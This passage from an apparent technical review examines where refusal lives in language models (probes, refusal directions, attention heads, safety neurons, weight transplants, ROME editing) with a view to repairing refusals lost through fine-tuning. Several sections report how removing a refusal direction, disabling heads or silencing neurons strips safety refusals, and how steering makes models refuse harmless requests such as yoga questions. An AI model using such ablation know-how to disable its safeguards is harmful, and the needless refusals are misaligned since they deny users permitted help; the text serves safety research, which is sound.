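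The Alpaca model lost its refusals through harmless training, and Cao and colleagues measured what happens then. They fitted probes on each original chat model, froze them, and applied them to all 138 fine-tuned versions. For each version they calculated how far apart the harmful and harmless scores were,

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}},$$

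where $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of scores within a group, and divided it by the same quantity in the original model. At the request's last token this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token the median was 0.38 in the versions whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others.

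The bank-robbery request fits the pattern. On a scale where the original Llama's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1, the robbery request scored 1.02 at the template's last token. Its score fell to 0.52 after Alpaca training but barely changed after GSM8K training, at 1.01.

Some change at the template's last token is expected, because fine-tuning trains the model on answers and every answer starts there. A control probe that detected only whether a request was long also lost separation there, with medians of 0.58 where refusal weakened and 0.72 where it didn't. But the harm score tracked the loss of refusal much more closely than the length score did. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change at this token caused the loss of refusal.

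### How much moral content affects refusal

A model that represents harm may also represent many other morally relevant concepts, such as dishonesty or greed. Reblitz-Richardson studied how much these representations affect refusal in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo, of which one might concern embezzling an employer's funds and the other managing them honestly. Copying part of one request's state into the run for the other changes both a refusal score and a moral-judgement score. Reblitz-Richardson limited the copy to the $k$ leading directions along which moral and neutral texts differ, and computed

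$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying only those } k \text{ directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}.$$

| Directions copied ($k$) | $R$ for refusal | $R$ for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying the harm direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal, so the other moral directions added nothing measurable. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. The evidence is limited, though. The amount transferred differed by 0.21 between refusal and judgement, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs. OLMo also refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in a graded test.

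In GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions depends on where each is measured, so it needs careful interpretation. The model's harm scores separate harmful from harmless prompts very well ($d' = 5.01$), and the harm direction at the request has a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later position. But when both directions come from the request's last token, the cosine is 0.977, because the two contrasts use much the same prompts there. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine is 0.49.

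Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. At layer 12, copying the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 in OLMo. The families therefore differ more in how much moral content affects refusal than in the gap between refusal and judgement. In Llama, copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B fell between Llama and OLMo, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it.

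Removing the refusal direction from Llama also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60.4%, whereas removing random directions left it at about 74.7%. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo barely changed its accuracy. An engineer who edits refusal in Llama should therefore test moral judgement as well as the usual arithmetic and general knowledge.

### What a good probe score shows

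A probe can often separate harmful from harmless requests in a model that has had no safety training, so a layer where it does so is not necessarily part of the safety machinery. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their chat versions. Probes could already detect harm in the base models and were not systematically more accurate in the chat versions. Lee and colleagues likewise found that base models separated the harmful and harmless prompts in their study almost as well as safety-trained models did.

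What did change was the effect of the MLP blocks on refusal. Weng and colleagues applied a refusal margin like $G$ above to the residual stream before and after each block, and compared the change on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$w^{l} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[G(x^{l+1}) - G(x^{l,\text{mid}})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[G(x^{l+1}) - G(x^{l,\text{mid}})\right].$$

This rose in all 18 pairs when summed over layers. So post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems mostly to have taught these models how to respond to harm they could already represent.

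A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts nearly perfectly in a model that rarely refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports this for Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model with little safety training. The probe at the model's best layer ranked every harmful prompt in the test above every harmless one.

A probe may also respond to wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on chat models' internal states and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually got above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of test prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled only 20.6% of one such set as harmless. It got 96.0% right when the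 researchers rephrased the same prompts.

Part of that failure may come from the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", which often doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model kept similar accuracy on two further-trained versions of it, but that a cut-off set on one dataset failed on another. On a separate set of prompts, those probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

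The finding that harm recognition survives fine-tuning depends on what the probe detects. A probe that detects suspicious wording would probably keep working even if the model had lost any deeper grasp of harm, because fine-tuning doesn't change the words of a prompt. Cao and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation by using pairs with identical word counts, and the scores at the request also held up on matched safe and unsafe prompts that share vocabulary. But on requests from new sources, their original cut-off for those scores caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests.

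The probe results therefore make it likely, but not certain, that the Alpaca model still recognizes harm. An engineer could get better evidence by asking it the reply-inversion question without steering. If the model answers that robbing a bank could cause harm and then explains how to do it, it still recognizes harm and can use that recognition in its answers.

### Harm recognition still influences refusal

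The two computations are still connected. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the harmfulness direction, so changing what a model represents about a request can change whether it refuses.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressed features that respond to particular kinds of harm in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on refusal features later in the network. The refusal features' suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 when the researchers suppressed random features. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer began with "I", as in "I cannot", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. But it had little effect on refusal in Llama when the researchers held the shared refusal features at their original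 values. The harm features seem to act mainly through the refusal features.

Weng and colleagues found a similar chain. Changing the outputs of early attention blocks changed how strongly the model leaned towards refusal, and resetting the later MLP blocks to their original outputs removed much of that change. Resetting later attention blocks removed substantially less.

Post-training may strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harm directions taken from late in pretraining steer the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from any stage of post-training steer it much more effectively. Intervening on harm recognition can therefore be a reasonable way to strengthen refusal, provided the connection still works.

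### Which part needs repair

"Safety is at layer 12" could mean that harm is easiest to detect there or that refusal depends on that layer, and these needn't involve the same direction. In Sarvam-30B, for example, Kompella and Mahajan found that at every layer the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal. Token position also matters. An engineer can steer at a single token, but an edit to a layer's weights applies at every token. Editing layer 20 to strengthen refusal at the end of the template will also change how that layer processes the request.

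A loss of refusal could come from a fault in harm recognition, in the production of refusals, or in the link between them. Two steering experiments should help to tell these apart:

| Fault | Harm score at the request | Adding the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Low | Restores refusal | Restores refusal |
| Link | Normal | Has little effect | Restores refusal |
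| Production of refusals | Normal | Has little effect | Has little effect |

Codestral-Mamba belongs in the last row. Amplifying its refusal direction either left the output unchanged or made it incoherent, so it probably needs training in how to refuse. The Alpaca model looks more like the middle row, though probe scores alone are not enough to conclude that. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also attributes the damage from harmless fine-tuning to a fragile "routing mechanism" on the output side. *HARC* (2026) proposes a repair that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

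A simple equation shows why a damaged link calls for its own repair. Let $s$ be a request's harm score and $r$ its score for refusal at the template's last token, both scaled so that the original model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful request is at 1. Suppose that

$$r = g s + b,$$

with $g = 1$ and $b = 0$ in the original model. In the versions that Cao and colleagues found had weakened refusals, harmless requests stayed near 0 and the gap between the groups shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size. In this simplified picture, $g$ fell to about 0.53 and $b$ didn't change.

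Adding a fixed refusal vector to every prompt raises $b$, which pushes harmless requests towards refusal as much as harmful ones. Restoring $g$ strengthens refusal only in proportion to the harm score. The difference is large for requests that have moved furthest, such as one for tools to scrape email addresses. After Alpaca training, that request still scored 0.90 for harm at the request but only 0.01 at the template's last token, and the model answered it. A fixed push strong enough to make the model refuse it would probably make the model refuse the average harmless request too.

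## Which directions, heads, neurons and layers carry refusal

The engineer's Alpaca model probably still recognizes harm, so a repair has to reach whatever turns that recognition into a refusal. The argument for repairing refusal where it was found assumes that a limited set of directions or components does this. Researchers have searched directions in the residual stream, attention heads, single neurons and whole blocks of weights for such a set. They have often found a small set that matters a great deal, and when they looked for a second, they often found one.

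### Directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a difference-in-means direction at every layer and every template token after the request. They then tested these candidates on separate prompts to choose one that suppressed refusal when removed, caused refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

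Removing the chosen direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma-7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. But any attention or MLP block can write along a direction, so finding one doesn't identify a specific component. They also removed the direction at every layer at once, which doesn't show at what depth it matters. And they kept only the best of many candidates, so a rather different direction might have worked nearly as well.

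*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* addresses that last question in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime, and others concerned requests that the model can't carry out, that treat it as a person, or that leave out necessary information. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The safety directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Part of the spread therefore comes from including categories as different as declining to help with a crime and telling a user that a question is incomplete.

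Directions with a cosine of 0.5 can still have a lot in common. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part of its own, $d_k = c + s_k$. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to one another and that every $s_k$ has the same length $|s|$. Then

$$\cos(d_j, d_k) = \frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + |s|^2},$$

so a cosine of 0.5 means that the shared part is as long as the separate part. Each direction then has a cosine of about 0.71 with $c$. The average of 11 such directions has a cosine of about 0.96 with $c$, because averaging shrinks the separate parts and leaves the shared part intact.

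The removal experiments fit this picture fairly well. On a test that pooled the categories, removing a direction from any one category changed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's, while for Qwen the figure ranged from 1% to 74%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. The individual percentages need some caution, though. The researchers also report that removing a safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing a general safety direction changed only 2% of Gemma's refusals.

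Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The researchers chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group, which made the selectivity score $\Delta$ zero at the start. At the reported steering strengths, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, $\Delta$ ended between −5 and +7 points, so none of these interventions would count as a repair. Some of the similarity comes from steering so hard that the models refused nearly everything, but the researchers describe the same trade-off at lower strengths.

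The wording of the replies did differ. Directions derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from harmful categories produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions share. For each category, they picked the ten features that were active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A few features recurred across the categories, but many appeared in only one or a few. Steering with the average of a category's ten features reproduced the effect of its direction, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect. This supports the idea that the categories share a core set of refusal features, and that a larger set of less widely shared features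 affects style and subject.

Some features also seem to take over when others are suppressed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that refusal depends on. Of the features they found, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive when the model refused normally. When the researchers suppressed only the active features instead of the whole set, they stopped over a third fewer refusals in Llama and almost two thirds fewer in Gemma. Suppressing a feature that stays inactive has no effect, so some of the inactive features must have become active once the others were suppressed. A list of the features active during an ordinary refusal would leave them out.

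### Attention heads

Two studies of attention heads appear to conflict. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that disabling a single well-chosen head made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more likely to answer harmful requests. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removed up to 20 selected heads from each of three other models, which changed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each model.

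The choice of models may explain some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which share a base model, and the effect was smaller in Vicuna. Srivastava and Panda used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A strong dependence on one head could be peculiar to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The two teams also chose their heads differently. Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by how much disabling them changed the model's output or internal states. Srivastava and Panda ranked them by how strongly they attended to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A head can attend to those instructions without contributing to refusal, and a model that learned to refuse during training may refuse without them. Srivastava and Panda's result is good evidence that the heads they chose are dispensable, but much weaker evidence about heads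 selected for their causal effect.

The kind of intervention probably matters even more. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways, by disrupting which tokens a head attends to and by shrinking what it writes to the residual stream. When they chose heads for their effect across a whole set of requests, disrupting attention had a large effect on safety, while shrinking the output changed the share of harmful answers by between −1 and +3 percentage points. Srivastava and Panda removed outputs, so the two studies agree where their methods are most alike.

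A head that attends to the wrong tokens still adds its output to the stream, and later layers may respond to that misleading output. The large effect from 2024 could therefore come partly from what a malfunctioning head adds, rather than from losing what it normally contributes. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, shrinking their outputs did weaken safety, by an average of 22 points on one set of requests and 30 on another. Individual heads seem to matter more for particular requests than for refusal in general.

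Another of their experiments is more informative about repair. They replaced the safety-trained model's attention weights with those of its base model and changed nothing else. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the safety-trained model. So even if refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat depend on certain heads, safety training doesn't appear to have stored much of the behaviour in those heads' weights. Restoring those weights to their safety-trained values might therefore recover very little of the behaviour.

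### How many neurons are enough

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons it takes to make a less safe model behave like a safety-trained one. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones. Their training method only rescaled the activations of MLP neurons, so each neuron kept its original pattern and output vector.

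They ran both versions of a model on the same answers and measured how much each neuron's activation differed. If $a_i(t)$ and $a'_i(t)$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at token $t$ in the two versions, its score over $T$ tokens is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i(t) - a'_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

They then had the less safe version generate an answer. Before each new token, they copied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons from the safety-trained version into the less safe one. This extends activation patching to a whole answer.

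Copying 20,000 neurons, which is 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma, restored most of the safety. Chen and colleagues report that this recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance. Their scores imply that it recovered 102%, 97% and 81% of the gain between the two versions on one set of harmful prompts, and 81%, 82% and 71% on another set, HarmBench. The scores come from a model trained to rate how unsafe an answer is, so they don't show how many of the safer answers were refusals.

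As a control, Chen and colleagues copied the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer and saw no improvement in safety, which makes their result much stronger. When they repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

This experiment gives limited evidence about location because the training could change only MLP neurons, so it couldn't have found an effect of safety training in the attention weights. The copied activations also include the effects of changes in earlier layers.

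About 15,000 of these neurons were also among the most important when Chen and colleagues trained for helpfulness instead of safety. When they replaced the shared neurons' activations in the safety-trained model with those from the helpfulness-trained model, its answers became more helpful and less safe in all three model families. Editing these neurons could therefore easily have side effects on ordinary requests.

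### Different methods choose different weights

A method can produce the same list of components every time even though other lists would also work. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared several methods of choosing weights in four instruction-trained models, including the engineer's Llama-3.1-8B. The methods chose whole rows of a weight matrix, where each row holds the weights that produce one output number. The researchers deleted rows by setting them to zero and did no further training.

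They looked for rows that push a model towards complying, so that deleting them would make it refuse more. In the toy model with three components, such rows would resemble C, which lowered the refusal score. Two of their methods estimate how much each row contributes to a refusal margin. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the margin among components by working backwards from the output. Integrated gradients adds up the margin's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual input. From either estimate, they computed a score for each row $i$,

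$$S_i = P_i^{\text{harmful}} - P_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda L_i.$$

$P_i$ ranks the row within its layer by how strongly it pushes towards compliance, on either harmful or matched harmless requests. $L_i$ ranks it by importance in ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect rows that are important there. The subtraction removes rows that help the model answer any request.

In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rows chosen by either method raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests from under 50% to between 82% and 95%. Refusal of the matched harmless requests stayed at 8% or below.

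Relevance propagation and integrated gradients selected largely different rows. Of the rows in the top 1% of either list, only 3% to 6% were on both, compared with about 0.5% for a random list. This held in all four models and for every category of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, relevance propagation selected more rows from late layers, and integrated gradients selected more from early ones. An engineer would therefore edit different layers of that model depending on the method, but refusals would rise with either.

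The choice of rows still mattered. Eswar and colleagues compared the rows chosen by relevance propagation with three random selections, each matching the number of chosen rows in every layer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after each kind of deletion.

| Category | Selected rows | Random rows in the same layers, average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate | 81 | 27 |
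| Crime | 93 | 26 |
| Adult content | 50 | 4 |
| Medical | 77 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 56 | 0.5 |

This matched control tests only one kind of edit, deletion. Deletion suits a row that pushes towards compliance, but a random row might need to be strengthened or changed to write something different. The random attention heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment also looked useless until training had optimized the edit. The control therefore shows that it matters which rows an engineer deletes, but it doesn't rule out a repair that edits other rows in another way.

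The edits would make poor repairs. Refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. The medical and legal edits required deleting so many rows that the models lost their mathematical ability. Eswar and colleagues release the edited models for research and mark them as unsuitable for deployment.

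Their comparison also shows why a stable list is weak evidence. A simple method that ranks rows by average activation gave nearly the same ranking on ordinary text from 8 samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994, higher than for either attribution method. But deleting the rows it chose for hateful requests lowered refusal from 49% to 12%. The 95% overlap that Chen and colleagues found between training runs is reassuring about their procedure, but their patching results and random controls are much stronger evidence that the neurons matter.

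Eswar and colleagues showed that deleting any of several sets of rows makes a model refuse more. They describe refusal as lying in a redundant subspace, but they didn't test which rows the unedited model needs in order to refuse, and they don't claim that any one set is necessary.

### Searching for backup neurons

To find the neurons a model depends on, a researcher has to remove them and account for other neurons taking over their function. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

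The researchers first used probes that separated harmful requests the model refused from harmless requests it answered, which narrowed about a million candidate neurons to around two thousand. They tested the highest-ranked candidates one at a time by setting each neuron to its average activation on safe requests. They counted a neuron as confirmed if this lowered the probability of a refusal opening by clearly more than the same change to control neurons did. They then silenced all the confirmed neurons and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in total.

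For text requests, between 48 and 130 refusal neurons were confirmed per model, around 0.01% of all neurons. Most were in the MLP blocks of the middle layers. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, it found 50 neurons and the second round found another 55.

Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found in later rounds as backups that were hidden while the main neurons worked. Many probably are, but each round tested only a limited number of candidates, so some may have been active all along and ranked too low to be tested in the first round.

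Silencing the full set lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on prompts like those in the search and by 2 to 21 points on prompts from a different source. On a third set of direct harmful requests, refusal fell by an average of 43 points, but the models varied widely. It fell by 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, where 48 neurons seem close to indispensable. It fell by 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B, where most refusals remained even after three rounds of looking for backups.

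Silencing the neurons also affected wording. Li and colleagues compared the fall in refusals, as identified by a judging model, with the fall in stock refusal phrases. In one model, refusals fell only 0.09 times as much as stock phrases, so silencing the neurons mostly made the model decline in other words. In other models the two measures fell by similar amounts. A search that scores the opening words of an answer can find neurons responsible for a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and miss those responsible for declining.

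The researchers repeated the search using harmful images paired with a neutral question. They confirmed no more than nine neurons in any model, and silencing these had no consistent effect on new prompts. Refusals prompted by an image may depend on many weak contributions, or on something other than single neurons. An engineer therefore can't assume that neurons found with text prompts also account for these refusals.

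Chen and colleagues needed 20,000 neurons and Li and colleagues found about a hundred, but the two studies had different criteria. Li and colleagues counted only neurons that each had a measurable effect of their own on how an answer begins. Chen and colleagues needed enough neurons to reproduce a safety-trained model's behaviour throughout an answer. A few neurons could be essential for starting a refusal but not nearly enough to produce safe answers in a model that lacks the rest.

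### Which layers' weights transfer refusal

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights between models, which is closer to what an engineer would edit. Besides the Qwen pair described earlier, they used Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on safety data. For each of three benchmarks, they used 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. The table shows how many of these prompts the hybrid models refused.

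| Pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Qwen | All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama | All MLP weights | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama | All attention weights | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Copying MLP weights transferred more refusals than copying attention weights every time. In the Qwen pair, this may only be because there are so many more MLP weights, as in the earlier test with 100 prompts. The Llama pair is better evidence, because its MLP blocks contain about four times as many weights as its attention blocks, but copying the MLP weights produced more than eight times as many refusals (42 against 5). This agrees with the finding that giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the base model's attention weights left it nearly as safe as before.

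The selector audit is weaker support than it first appears. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the rows that relevance propagation ranked highest came from the matrices that feed MLP neurons, but those matrices contain about two thirds of all the rows it could have chosen.

Zong and colleagues then searched for the layers that matter most by adding MLP weights in four-layer blocks, best first, as in the test with 100 prompts. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six. They conclude that the refusal they could transfer is concentrated in those layers.

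However, the margins were small. In four of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next best block by one refusal (7 to 6 and 10 to 9 in the Qwen pair, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 in the Llama pair). In the other two they tied, once with four other blocks at 3 refusals and once with every other block at 0. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting other safe answers. Finding the same layers in two model families is suggestive, but searches within a family use the same two models, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

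Chance can easily produce differences of this size. In a test of over-refusal, Zong and colleagues added the seven Qwen blocks in three different orders. Every order produces the same final model, but that model refused 3 of 30 harmless prompts in two of the runs and 6 in the other, because its answers are generated with some randomness.

Copying half of a network at a time, including attention weights, gives less consistent results about depth. On the larger set of 100 prompts for the Qwen pair, the second half of the layers transferred 44 refusals and the first half 24, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while the second half transferred none on either. An engineer could reasonably start looking around layers 8 to 11, but these counts don't justify ignoring the rest of the network.

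The blocks also combine differently in the two pairs. On TwinPrompt, the seven Qwen blocks produced 25 refusals in total when copied one at a time, more than the 19 they produced together. The eight Llama blocks produced only 3 in total when copied one at a time, but 21 together. The Qwen blocks therefore behave somewhat like the OR gate described earlier, and the Llama blocks more like the AND gate. Searching one block at a time would work reasonably well for the Qwen pair but would miss almost all of the refusal in the Llama pair.

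In five of the six searches, adding safety-trained weights made the model refuse less at some point. On SGXSTest, for example, the Llama hybrid refused 8 harmful prompts with six blocks but only 4 with seven. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, but the pattern also appeared in the larger test.

In the Qwen pair, over-refusal transferred along with refusal when all the MLP weights were copied. The model then declined 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, whereas copying the attention weights caused no such mistakes. The Llama hybrid declined no harmless TwinPrompt requests, but only five were suitable for testing it. It declined 3 of 18 on SGXSTest. Zong and colleagues suggest that the safety behaviour in the Llama pair may be more selective, but the samples are too small to settle this.

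### Concentrated, but with more than one sufficient set

The first premise, that a limited set of components or directions produces refusal, is right in one sense. Chen et al. and Eswar et al. both found that a few per cent of neurons or rows could make a model safer or more prone to refuse, while randomly chosen ones in the same layers could not. If refusal were spread evenly through the network, the random ones should have worked about as well.

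Refusal is concentrated enough to find, but more than one set of components can carry it. Two methods found nearly disjoint sets of rows that each increased refusal, and repeated searches found neurons and features that a single search had missed. If several sets can support a repair, it makes sense to choose the one whose edit does the least damage to helpfulness and other abilities, even if another set ranked higher in the search.

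If several routes could each produce a refusal, damage to only one of them shouldn't have been enough to make the Alpaca model stop refusing. Training on harmless data probably weakened many routes at once, or changed something they all depend on. A search for the components that produce refusal in the original Llama could find every route and still miss something they all depend on, just as the map of the toy model missed component C.

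## Stored facts: tracing results against editing success

Even a complete list of the components that produce refusal wouldn't tell the engineer which ones to edit. Researchers first tested the link between location and editing using facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. Facts are convenient because each has a short prompt and a single correct answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where a model seemed to store each of several hundred facts with where an edit could change it, and found almost no relation.

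### How tracing came to guide editing

The localization method under test was causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had used to look for facts. It is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. In the first run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves its internal states. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third, the researcher keeps the same noise but restores one saved state. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that state matters to the prediction.

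Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

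They then built an editor, ROME (rank-one model editing), to change facts at that place. ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory. The neuron activations at the end of the subject's name form a key $k_*$, and the block's output $Wk_*$ is what the memory returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the model predict "Paris". It then replaces $W$ with

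$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the block now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it reduces interference with other memories.

ROME changes one fact in one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended it to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. They traced facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, and chose to edit layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME applied to one fact after another.

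The success of these editors made the tracing results look like a good guide to where to edit. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL, and edits around layer 18, fairly close to the tracing peak, carried over best to reworded prompts. But they compared averages over many facts. If a model stored most facts around layer 6 and a few around layer 20, the averages could agree without showing where to edit those few.

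Hase told the podcast host Filan (2024), in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, that the project began with about 20% of the facts, which seemed to be stored in later layers. His team expected better results from editing those facts there, but editing early layers still worked better.

### A score for tracing and a score for editing

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J and CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false alternative. They kept 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, starting from the original model each time, and compared two scores for each fact at each layer.

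The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoration brings back. If $p$ is the probability of the true answer,

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, because one layer alone has only a small effect, and took the largest value over the prompt's tokens. The rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the probability $q$ of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

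$$R = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}}.$$

For one prompt about the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise reduced this to 0.001. The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose that restoring the layers around layer 6 brings the probability back to 0.462, so $T = 0.461/0.922 = 0.5$. Suppose also that an edit at layer 6 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.96, so $R = 0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$. If restoring the layers around layer 17 recovers only a tenth of the lost probability, we would expect an edit there to do clearly worse. We would also expect facts with a high $T$ to have a high $R$ when edited at layer 6.

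### Tracing didn't predict success

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the edited layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

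These numbers are evidence that tracing does not pick the best layer for a given fact, and that the choice of layer matters a great deal to whether ROME works. The 94.7% is easy to overinterpret, however, because nearly all of the explained variation is the difference between layer 28, the last layer, and the other eight tested. ROME averaged above 96% at each of those eight, and the errors reported for these regressions imply that its average at layer 28 was close to zero.

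The architecture explains that failure. ROME changes what an MLP block writes at the end of the subject's name, and a later attention block has to carry the change to the position where the answer starts. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention block follows it. The result is therefore a strong reason not to use ROME at layer 28, but it is much less useful for choosing between layers 5 and 17.

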